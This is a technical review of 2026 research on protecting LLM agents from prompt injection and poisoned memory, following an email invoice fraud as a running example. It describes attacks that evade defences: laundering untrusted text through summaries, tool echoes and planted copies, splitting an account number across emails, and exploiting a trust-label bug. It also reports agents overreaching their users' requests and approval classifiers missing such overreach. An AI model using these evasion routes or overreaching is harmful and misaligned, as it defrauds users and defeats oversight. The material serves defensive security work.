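$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

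If every run finishes, the distance is zero and the emails make no difference. If 10% of runs halt with one email and none with the other, the distance is at most 5%.

The guarantee depends on developers labelling data sources correctly and putting checks in front of sensitive tools. It also weakens when a program endorses untrusted data (treats it as trusted), as an assistant that pays emailed invoices must. For such programs, the machine-checked proof still covers the protection of secrets, but it no longer rules out untrusted data influencing actions such as those payments.

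This happened in their tests of Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. Randori's planner decides which values to endorse before it sees any untrusted data. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of information-flow defences, but it is very close to the Marlow fraud. They ran each pairing of task and attack three times per model, so this attack succeeded in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2.

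The other 1,294 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because in 97 of the 144 pairings the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in the planner's program. Separating the two models was generally enough to stop these attacks.

Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with policy checks on. Part of the difference may be because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Removing endorsement reduced Randori's completion rate from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus.

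*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses implicit flows by recording what influenced each part of a tool call. If an agent calls a file-writing tool because of text in an error log, the choice of tool counts as untrusted, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Untrusted text can supply a value only through a conversion approved for one particular field. The call itself, including any retry, must be authorised separately. Under this rule, approving Marlow's account number would not authorise a second payment.

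In 400 tests on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised calls, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. The guarantee holds only if the software records every influence on a call, which is difficult when a language model chooses the call. If an influence is unknown, the gate refuses the call.

### Trojan Hippo Bench

Das and colleagues built their benchmark specifically to test poisoned memory. The agent is an email assistant, and the attacker wants it to forward private information. The attacker can write the sender name, subject and body of an incoming email, but can't impersonate the user or access the memory directly. The attacker knows the agent's instructions, memory design and tools, but not the model's weights. The only feedback the attacker receives is a stolen message.

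The user asks the assistant to read the inbox, and the attacker's instruction gets into memory. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions something private about one of five topics: finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in that message to the attacker.

The researchers tested four forms of memory: an explicit list of facts, Mem0's extracted facts, chunk search over past conversations, and a sliding window.

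An automated search develops a separate attack for each combination of topic, memory form and defence. In each round, a language model writes eight variants of the email. The program tries each one on a fresh copy of the agent, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. The search stops at a score of 10 or after 40 rounds. The researchers then try the best email on four new cases with different wording and personal details. Each figure is based on 60 runs, from four cases, five topics and three repetitions.

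They tested four defences:

- **User messages only** keeps the assistant's replies out of memory.
- **No untrusted write** stops saving anything once the assistant has read the inbox in a session.
- **Length limit** cuts each memory to 80 characters, so that a long instruction breaks up.
- **Provable policy** is the whole-session labelling described above.

The table gives attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions.

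| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Chunk search | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| User messages only | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| No untrusted write | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Length limit | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable |
| Provable policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without defences, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded from 15% of the time with the explicit list to 85% with Mem0, and the provable policy again reduced this to zero. Running the search against GPT-5 would have cost too much, so the researchers reused the emails developed for GPT-5-mini. Against GPT-5, these emails worked 70% of the time with chunk search but never with Mem0.

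The figures are less precise than they would be with 60 independent runs. Every attack rate in the paper is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the three repetitions nearly always agreed and that there were effectively only 20 separate tests. Zero successes in 60 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and zero in 20 with up to about 14%. This matters for the first three defences, which are supported only by test results. The order of the harmless sessions also made a large difference. When the researchers shuffled them in 20 further trials of the sliding window, 14 trials had 100% attack success and the rest had much less.

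Some attacks may not have used memory. Without memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaked the user's message 5% of the time, perhaps because the assistant read the malicious email again in the inbox. The provable policy should also block leaks through the inbox, because reading it makes the session untrusted.

### Two averages of the same results

To measure what the defences cost, Das and colleagues also tested seven kinds of legitimate task:

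- Recalling facts the user supplied.
- Recalling such facts after about a million tokens of other text.
- Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions.
- Recalling something from a session in which it read the inbox.
- Replying to an email with content the user supplies.
- Replying with facts stored during a session in which it read the inbox.
- Replying with a mixture of inbox content and facts from earlier sessions.

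With chunk search and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the provable policy had an arithmetic mean of 71% across these kinds of task but a harmonic mean of 0. If $u_i$ is the success rate for kind $i$, the two means are

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} u_i, \qquad \mathrm{HM} = \frac{7}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} 1/u_i}$$

As any $u_i$ approaches zero, $1/u_i$ grows without limit, so the harmonic mean also approaches zero, however high the other scores are. The arithmetic mean falls by at most 1/7 for each kind of task that fails.

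The defence that stores only user messages is a milder case. Recall of the assistant's own suggestions fell to 25%, while scores on the other kinds of task stayed close to 100%. Six scores of 100% and one of 25% give an arithmetic mean of 89% and a harmonic mean of $7/(6+4)$, or 70%, which match the published figures.

Under the provable policy, five kinds of task worked and two failed completely, giving an arithmetic mean of 71% and a harmonic mean of 0. Das and colleagues report that the two failures were replying with content from the user and replying with facts stored during an inbox session. The harmonic mean is the better warning for an accounts assistant that must read invoices and then pay them, but it would be 0 whether one kind of task failed or six. The "no untrusted write" defence has the same two means, yet it allows some replies and instead prevents the assistant from remembering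 anything it read in the inbox. A reviewer therefore needs the results for each kind of task.

The 71% mean seems too high. Replying with a mix of inbox content and older facts requires both reading the inbox and sending an email, so the provable policy should have blocked this kind of task too. Three of the seven kinds would then score zero, and the mean could be at most 57%. Perhaps drafted replies count as successes even if the assistant doesn't send them, or perhaps the software allowed emails that it should have blocked.

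### The rerun of the provable policy

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues, who were testing a rival design based on user approval, reported a rerun of the benchmark in which some attacks succeeded against the provable policy. With the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks (10%) succeeded on both the explicit list and Mem0. Without any defence, the rates were 10% on the explicit list and 15% on Mem0, so the policy made no difference to the rate on the explicit list.

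According to the paper's appendix, the four successful attacks got through because the benchmark's code keeps two separate records of whether a session is trusted. Searching the inbox with `search_emails` updates one record, but `send_email` checks the other. In each attack's log, the assistant reads untrusted email, then a check still finds the session trusted and lets the message be sent.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a gap in enforcement, not a counterexample to the policy, and that seems right. The proof assumes that every reading tool updates the label that the sending tools check, and this code didn't meet that assumption. They also point out that the logs don't show whether poisoned memory triggered the messages, since the assistant might have been following instructions in an email it had just found in the inbox.

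The bug might also explain the unexpectedly high mean of 71%, if the assistant used `search_emails` for the tasks that mix old and new information. The original tests may have missed the bug because the attacked agents used the other reading tool, `read_all_emails`. Both explanations are guesses, and checking the run logs could confirm them or rule them out. Jiang and colleagues also report a 5% attack success rate on Mem0 for both Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it under the same policy, but they discuss only the GLM-5 cases when describing the bug.

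A reviewer could find this kind of bug without staging an attack. The benchmark's assistant has two tools for reading email and three for sending it, which makes six pairs. For each pair, the reviewer has the assistant read a harmless email and then try to send one in the same session. The software should block the send every time. In the code that Jiang and colleagues examined, `search_emails` followed by `send_email` would have failed this test.

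## Checking that the untrusted label survives rewriting

The benchmark code lost the label because two email tools used different records. A label can also disappear when every tool works as its programmer intended. When the accounts assistant rewrites the Marlow email as a note in its own words, the note is new data, and the software has to trace it back to the email to keep the label.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, rewriting the stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source placed on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory stopped the unauthorised actions that resulted.

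### Three ways to launder an account number

Louck describes three kinds of laundering. In the simplest, the agent summarises untrusted content in its own words. For example, the email says that Marlow has changed banks, and the assistant writes the note "Marlow Paper: account 4471 0926". The note contains nothing suspicious and the assistant is now its author, so if the gate checks only who wrote it, the payment goes through.

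A trusted tool can also repeat the attacker's text. Suppose the assistant sends the number to a tool that checks whether account numbers are well formed, and the tool returns "Marlow Paper, 4471 0926, valid". The answer is correct, because the thief's account number is well formed. But if the software trusts everything this tool returns, the false number becomes trusted data.

The thief can also fake agreement by sending one email as Marlow's billing office, another as its finance director and a third as its bank. A defence that treats a claim as true when it appears in several notes will then accept the false number.

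Louck calls a defence malleable if steps like these can raise the trust it gives to an item. If $D(x)$ is the trust level that the defence gives to item $x$, and $\tau$ is some sequence of laundering steps, a malleable defence allows

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

for at least one $x$ and $\tau$. The symbol $\sqsupset$ means "is more trusted than".

### MemLineage's graph of influences

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a defence that records which memories influenced which. Each entry carries its writer's digital signature, so an attacker can't insert a note in the assistant's name. Signatures alone don't stop laundering, because the assistant did write the laundered summary. In the paper's tests, a version with only signatures blocked entries from an unregistered writer but let laundered ones through.

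MemLineage therefore adds a graph. When the agent writes a new entry, the software draws an edge to it from each entry that was in the model's input, its "parents". Each edge has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the new entry. Each entry also has a distrust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$ gets the level

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

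The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the entry inherits the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough. For example, if the Marlow email has level 3, its edge to the note has weight 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the note also gets level 3. A gate then blocks sensitive actions that rely on the note.

Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists along such a chain. If an entry has level 2 or 3, and every edge on a path from it to a later entry has a weight above the threshold, the later entry also has level 2 or 3. The proof goes one edge at a time. The untrusted parent counts towards the maximum at each step, so the new entry's level can't fall below 2.

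### The estimate inside the theorem

One weak edge is enough to break the chain. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with weights that shrink at each rewriting:

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

$K$ is the number of rewritings between the email and the final note. The label survives only if the threshold is below the last weight on the path, which is the smallest.

| Rewritings | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested threshold at which the label survived |
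|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A developer who tested only one rewriting might choose a threshold of 0.5, but the label would then disappear at the third rewriting. Raising the threshold weakens the defence, although it sounds stricter. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for agents that may rewrite a note five times. They tested only a few values, and by the formula any threshold below about 0.216 would work.

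A script generated the shrinking weights, and a real judge might score the edges differently. Each weight covers only one step, so if the fifth note copies the account number exactly from the fourth, a good judge should score the edge between them as highly as the first edge.

But the example does show that the theorem depends on the weights, which a second language model estimates in one version of MemLineage. If that model underestimates even one weight on the path, the theorem no longer applies, and the false number can end up trusted. This version's prevention guarantee therefore depends on the second model, which acts as a detector.

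An attacker can try to cause that mistake, since the judge reads the attacker's text. Ouyang and Hou pass the text to the judge as quoted data and tell the judge not to follow instructions in it, which reduces the risk without removing it. They also show the judge at most 20 candidate parents, and only the first 2,000 characters of each. This prevents an attacker from swamping the judge with text, but an attacker may be able to exploit the character limit. If the account number comes later in a long email, the judge may miss the connection between the email and the note.

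When no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage marks the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the defence by keeping every parent's weight from exceeding the threshold. In one of their tests, with a threshold of 0.3, the harmful action went through when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.2, but the gate blocked it when the weight was 0.5. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks some direct reminders from the user, which have no parents either.

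### Counting every parent

A simpler version, called Coarse, gives every parent a weight of 1, so no model has to estimate the weights. As long as the threshold is below 1, the theorem depends only on a complete list of parents. But a note about the office coffee order becomes untrusted if the Marlow email happened to be in the model's input.

Ouyang and Hou used Coarse for their main result, in which none of three memory attacks succeeded. The attacks followed a fixed script with no language model, so each result is a single check of the program's logic. They also ran a two-session test with live models. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials with no defence and in none with MemLineage, though the latter result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

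Even Coarse can miss a parent. In the theory, every entry in the model's input counts as a parent, but the published software uses only the most recent list of retrieved entries for the next note. Suppose the assistant retrieves the Marlow email, then looks up Marlow's old invoices, and then writes the note. As Ouyang and Hou describe the code, the second list would replace the first, so the note's parents would not include the email even though the model could still read it. They don't report testing this sequence, so it would be a good test for a reviewer to run.

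### Fixing authority when text arrives

In Louck's defence, TMA-NM, software outside the model labels text as it enters memory by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. This avoids estimating influence. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action, the agent's own notes may only inform an answer, and outside text can't authorise anything.

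Everything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted, however harmless it looks, so the assistant's note about Marlow inherits the email's label. The software labels a tool's output as untrusted if any of the inputs was, without tracing the data through the tool. The format checker's reply about account 4471 0926 therefore remains untrusted because the number was. Planting copies of the number doesn't help the attacker either, since the gate allows an untrusted number only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment.

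The tool rule is safe but can be inconvenient. Suppose the assistant reads "Marlow Paper" on an emailed invoice and uses that name to look up the account number in the firm's own supplier register. Because the name is untrusted, the rule labels the account number untrusted too, even though it is genuine. A developer may therefore add an exception for the register. This is reasonable if outsiders can't change the register, but the reviewer should ask for a list of all such exceptions.

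The scheme also assumes that the software identifies each channel correctly. If the firm's mail system delivers outside email through a connection the software treats as a trusted tool, the false number gets a trusted label from the start.

### What the three theorems cover

Louck wrote a simplified model of agent memory in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to check them. It has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two trusted confirmations. A checking program explored every state that this small system can reach. Louck states three theorems about it:

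- A gate that decides from an item's text, or from an influence edge derived from that text, can be defeated. The checker found an example with three steps: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the software doesn't record the origin when text is written, an attack can succeed, so recording it is necessary within the model.
- If the software records the origin and enforces the rules above, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

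Real memories have far more than three slots. To extend the third theorem, Louck used an inductive argument, which shows that a safe system stays safe after any single step. The checker started from every state that met the safety condition, including ones the system could never reach, and confirmed that each step preserved it. There are four kinds of step:

1. Writing only fills empty slots, so it can't change an entry that the agent has already acted on.
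2. Paraphrasing changes an entry's text and edges, but the gate looks only at its origin.
3. Raising an entry's authority requires two trusted confirmations.
4. Acting is possible only if the safety condition already holds for that action.

None of these reasons depends on the number of slots or sessions, but Louck made that last generalisation by hand and describes a fully machine-checked proof for memories of any size as future work.

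The second step assumes away the hardest practical problem, which is tracing rewritten text back to its sources. In the model, paraphrasing edits an entry in place, so the entry keeps its origin. In a real agent, a summary is usually a new entry, and the software has to find the sources and copy the least trusted label among them. The theorem shows that the rule is safe if the software does this, but a product can still fail to do it correctly. Louck also ran exhaustive checks on the actual program. These are better evidence about that program than the small model is, but they don't cover another developer's memory system.

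The first theorem covers only edges that come from an item's text, such as those scored by MemLineage's language-model judge. It doesn't cover Coarse edges, which depend on the record of what the software put in the model's input. The attacker can't change that record by rewording an email. With a complete list of parents, Coarse and TMA-NM's inheritance rule do nearly the same thing.

### The comparison over eight models

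Louck then compared four defences and a no-defence baseline on eight models from six companies. Every model faced 24 tests for each kind of attack. The laundering figures average the three kinds of laundering.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
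| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but did no better than no defence against laundered ones. TMA-NM stopped every attack of both kinds and still allowed the confirmed legitimate actions. Its inconvenience, shown in the last column, is that the user must approve every genuine change of bank details that arrives only by email.

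The table is less informative about the rival products. The paper is a preprint by one author, Louck, who designed the winning defence, the benchmark and the versions of the rivals. This is common in security research. Louck has also released the code and described each rival's decision rule, which makes the problems easy to find.

The row for CaMeL and FIDES is the least useful. Louck's version assumes that memory is clean, so it doesn't label retrieved notes as untrusted and allows the payment. Against these attacks, its results therefore match those of no defence in every column. A firm that used FIDES and labelled everything from memory as untrusted could get a very different result. The row is a fair warning to a firm that protects single sessions but not memory, but it doesn't show how well either product can perform.

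The lineage row has a similar problem. Louck's version resisted planted copies but failed on summaries and tool echoes, because laundering removed the lineage edge and the program treated content without an edge as trusted. Ouyang and Hou's Coarse version keeps the edge when the agent summarises a retrieved document, and it blocked that attack in their own tests. So 47% is plausible for a lineage system that loses edges, but it is not a measured failure rate for MemLineage.

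In a smaller test with three models, Louck changed the lineage version to refuse any action whose source was unclear. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time because the lineage graph correctly linked the tool's output to a trusted source. This is the paper's best evidence that tool outputs need their own rule. The change also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source.

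TMA-NM's zeros follow almost automatically from its rule, because the benchmark supplies the correct origin labels and the gate refuses unconfirmed values with an untrusted origin. The language model affects only whether the agent tries to make the payment. More runs would add little, since the likely failures are in the labelling, which the benchmark doesn't test.

Two further tests come closer to a real product. In one, agents looked things up over several turns while the software tracked the origin of each value. Attacks succeeded in 61.7% of runs without a defence and in none of the 128 runs with TMA-NM. In the other, Louck connected TMA-NM to the memory program Mem0. The attack rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 runs, even though Mem0 had rewritten the stored text. The labels survived because TMA-NM keeps its own record outside Mem0. Both tests used only a few scenarios.

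### Which value the model used

The gate can read the exact account number in a payment request, but it is harder to tell where the model got it. The assistant may have had the user's request, six old notes and two emails in its input, and nothing in the payment request shows which of them the number came from.

One shortcut is to search the input for the same number. Louck used text matching as a stand-in in a supporting study of 4,032 runs, and warns that an attacker could disguise a value to evade it. MemLineage's gate also looks for memories mentioned in a tool call's values. Suppose one email says that Marlow's new account number begins with 4471, and another says that it ends with 0926. If the assistant joins the halves, a text search for 4471 0926 finds no untrusted source, because no stored entry contains the full number. TMA-NM's published procedure allows a payment if it finds no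 untrusted entry behind the number, so with text matching this payment would go through.

TMA-NM's main comparison avoids this weakness because the benchmark records each item's origin directly. But Louck acknowledges that real deployments still have a gap when a model combines fragments in its own reasoning, and suggests passing values through the system with labels attached, as CaMeL and FIDES do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes attaching the source to each specific value in a tool call, so that the system can't treat one value as trusted because of a trusted memory about something else.

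Checking account numbers against the finance manager's list of payees avoids the tracing problem, because a number pieced together from two emails still isn't on the list. A list doesn't work for values that can't be known in advance, such as the text of an email.

The most cautious approach is to assume influence rather than estimate it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, point out that no program can decide in general whether a text affected a model's later choices. Their defence treats everything the agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted until a check outside the model clears it. They also keep free-form summaries out of trusted memory and accept only entries that fit a fixed format. A supplier record with a false account number would still fit that format, so passing the format check should not remove the untrusted label.

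Ouyang and Hou measured how much ordinary work such caution blocks, using 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together. Labelling the whole input allowed none, while checking each value separately allowed 9 and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. In some cases the software replaced a false account number with the one from a trusted bill. But the benchmark specified which sources were trusted, and a real accounts system would have to provide that information itself.

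### Tracing the source after the payment

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to find where an action came from after the agent has finished. It builds a graph of sources, memory entries and tool calls from the log and keeps it across sessions. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of untrusted text: an exact marker that the software planted in the source, shared wording, or similar meaning.

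If the check finds no trace of the untrusted text, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if that text had been replaced with something neutral. This can catch implicit flows, such as the influence of a false claim that an invoice is overdue.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action. It detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. In 10 of the 13 misses, the agent had rewritten the content, or stored it and used it later, so it bore little similarity to the original. So this tool too can miss rewritten content, although it catches most cases.

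NeuroTaint may also miss planted copies, because it replaces one source at a time. If two emails both claim that the invoice is overdue, replacing either one leaves the other. The language model may then correctly answer that the assistant would have paid anyway, which makes each email look harmless. Cai and colleagues discuss sources that cause an action only in combination, but not this case.

For comparison, they ran a version of FIDES on the same scenarios. It missed 92 of the 200 flows, some of them because its labels did not carry over between sessions, and flagged 106 of the 200 harmless cases. Some of those false alarms reflect a difference in purpose, since it is reasonable to assume influence that can't be ruled out when deciding whether to allow an action, but not when investigating what happened.

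NeuroTaint detects the influence of untrusted content, but too late to stop a payment to Marlow's false account. It could still help the firm find which email supplied the number and what other payments that email influenced. It doesn't distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence. If an assistant pays emailed invoices, NeuroTaint would correctly flag many legitimate payments as influenced by email, and someone would have to sort through them.

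### When the conversation is shortened

Compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, can lose many labels at once. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how it makes coding agents lose the record of where text came from. The Marlow email, the user's requests and the assistant's own remarks all go into one summary. If the program inserts that summary into the agent's trusted instructions, the false account number has more authority than before.

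Compaction can also drop the user's restrictions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces the ConPACT test set for this problem and warns that agents may then skip checks that the user required. For example, a summary might omit the finance manager's instruction to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the summaries kept only 17% of user restrictions on average. Extracting the restrictions separately and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them.

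Compaction can mislead an agent even when every label is correct. Suppose the manager writes "pay Marlow 4,200" and later "don't pay Marlow yet". If compaction keeps only the first message, its label is still correct, because the manager did write it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) criticises Louck's rule on these grounds, because the rule checks an item's origin but would accept user messages that are repeated, missing or out of order. The paper's own gate bases its decision on the complete sequence of user messages, in their original order, and refuses the action if any of that sequence is missing or altered.

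### Questions for the developer

A reviewer can put the following questions to a developer and check most of the answers with harmless text.

- What label does a note get if the model had both trusted and untrusted text in its input? The reviewer can have the assistant read an outside email, look up a trusted record and then save a note. The note should be untrusted.
- Does a separate memory program receive the labels? If it merges two notes, the result should get the less trusted label, and a later edit shouldn't clear it.
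- Does the software estimate influence with a model? If so, the developer should supply the miss rate under attack and explain what happens when the estimate is low, missing or late.
- Does the untrusted label survive compaction? The reviewer can put an outside email in a long conversation, continue until the program shortens it, and then request a test payment. The gate should still refuse.
- Are the user's restrictions and cancellations stored outside the summary? The reviewer can give an instruction, cancel it, force a compaction and see whether the assistant acts on the original.
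- Which tools produce trusted output, and does that depend on their input? An account number from an email should still be untrusted after it passes through a format checker, a translator or a spreadsheet.
- How does the gate find the source of a value? The reviewer can split a dummy account number between two emails and ask the assistant to pay it. If the payment goes through, the gate is probably matching text.

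## Checking who may approve untrusted content

Suppliers that really have changed banks usually say so by email, so the accounts assistant can't pay them without endorsement. Louck tested TMA-NM without the part that lets outside information gain approval. Attacks still failed, but the agents completed 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

Endorsement also gives the thief a new target. If the thief can get a false account number approved, the software's careful tracking of the label up to that point doesn't help.

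### Two conditions on approval

Louck sets two conditions for endorsement. Untrusted data must not influence the decision to trust it, and only an already trusted party may raise the data's label. A product breaks the first condition if the Marlow email can persuade the assistant to write "already checked by phone" on the finance manager's approval screen. It breaks the second if it accepts a reply from the email's sender as confirmation.

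Louck calls these conditions robust declassification and transparent endorsement, after *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), but the original definitions are different. Declassification means releasing a secret. As *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains, robust declassification means that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Transparent endorsement means that whoever supplied a value could already read it.

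The original definition of transparent endorsement rules out a trick that Louck's wording allows. Suppose a paper merchant emails a quote and asks the assistant to record it as one pound below the lowest rival quote. The merchant can't see the rival quotes, so he has supplied a figure without knowing what it is. A trusted manager might approve the figure because it looks like any other quote. If a developer claims "nonmalleable" endorsement, the reviewer should ask which definition applies.

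### Confirmation by independent sources

Under TMA-NM, the two independent sources that confirm an account number could be the firm's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service. To count as independent, the sources must have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data source, so two services from the same vendor count as one source.

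Louck tested this rule on three models by having compromised sources confirm the attacker's value.

| Compromised sources | Confirmations required | Attack success, ownership ignored | Attack success, ownership checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two with the same owner | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The gate did not stop the attacks that failed in the 67% rows, because two accepted confirmations are enough to open it. Those attacks probably failed because the model didn't attempt the action.

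In another test, Louck varied the required number of confirmations from one to four. None of 18 attacks succeeded at any setting, including one confirmation, which Louck calls insecure. The attacker had no compromised source in that test, so the result isn't evidence that two confirmations are safer than one.

Checking ownership is easier than checking for shared data. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper receives the same false email and updates the supplier register by hand. The register has its own keys and owner, but it now confirms the thief's number. The rule against shared data would disqualify the register, but only if the gate had a record of where the bookkeeper got the number. Louck acknowledges that hidden dependencies like this remain a risk.

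If Marlow really has changed banks, the register still contains the old number and can't confirm the new one. A small firm may then have only one source left. Louck doesn't know how often two sources are available in practice. When they aren't, TMA-NM asks the user.

### What an approval has to cover

If the software records only that the manager clicked "approve", the assistant could use that approval for something else. In TMA-NM, an approval is a single-use token for one specific action. It contains:

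- The tool, so that approving a payment doesn't also approve adding the account to the payee list.
- The value, so that nobody can swap the account number between the approval and the payment.
- The amount, so that 4,200 can't become 42,000.
- A number used only once, so that the assistant can't pay the same invoice twice on one approval.
- The time, so that the gate can reject an old approval.

The gate compares the token with the payment when the payment is executed. A reviewer can test this by approving a dummy payment, changing one digit before it goes out, and then trying to send the original payment twice.

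### How carefully people approve

An approval tied to the right payment offers no protection if the manager didn't read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test for Anthropic, a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one of each tester's prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

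Anthropic published these figures to support replacing human approval with a model. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a finance manager would probably be more careful with the firm's money. Part of the decline may also be because testers who click without reading could reach 50 prompts sooner. Still, a refusal rate this low makes it hard to treat a click as evidence that someone checked.

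Asking users for approval less often may not stop them from approving actions that go beyond their request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

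Some of that difference is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts they would have refused. But even counting automatic refusals, the group with standing rules stopped about 40% of out-of-task actions, compared with about 60% for the group that decided every time. Not all the approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, initiative a user might welcome.

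User review also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

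Developers sometimes reduce the number of prompts by having the agent remember past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. For example, an assistant might stop asking about new bank details after ten approvals, even if the manager approved them only because they were busy.

A useful prompt for the Marlow payment would show the old account number beside the new one and label the new one as coming from an outside email. But the manager still couldn't tell from eight digits who owns the account. A better screen would have the manager phone Marlow on a number already on file and type in the account number that Marlow reads out. The software could then compare it with the number from the email, so the manager could no longer approve the payment by clicking through out of habit.

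### A model as the approver

In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a higher miss rate in real use. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

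This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs from its input, so text in an email can't reach the classifier directly. This helps meet the condition that untrusted data must not influence the decision to trust it.

But the classifier also loses information it would need for the Marlow payment. It would receive "pay Marlow's invoice" and a payment to 4471 0926, but nothing to show whether the number came from an email or the supplier register. An approver in this position needs the source of the number without the sender's arguments.

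### How PerMIT works

PerMIT, the design that Jiang and colleagues were testing when they found the bug in Trojan Hippo Bench, sends every such decision to one confirmation gate. It trusts only text that the user typed and exact values that someone has approved at the gate. All tool output is untrusted, and so is text that the user pastes. (A manager who retypes the number from the Marlow email would get around this rule.)

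Like FIDES, PerMIT separates a planner from a quarantined reader, but its planner can't look inside a variable until someone approves the content. The planner receives only opaque handles, names such as `h3` that reveal nothing about the content. A search returns the same kind of handle whether or not it finds anything, so the planner can't tell from the handle if the search succeeded.

The Marlow fraud would go as follows:

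1. The assistant fetches the email. The software stores the text as untrusted and tells the planner only that the tool has run.
2. The planner asks for a note about supplier details. The reader writes one, which stays untrusted, and the planner gets the handle `h2`.
3. Three weeks later, the user types "Pay Marlow Paper 4,200". The planner asks the reader for Marlow's account number and gets `h3`.
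4. The planner calls the payment tool with `h3`. The gate shows the approver the exact digits, the user's instruction and the source.
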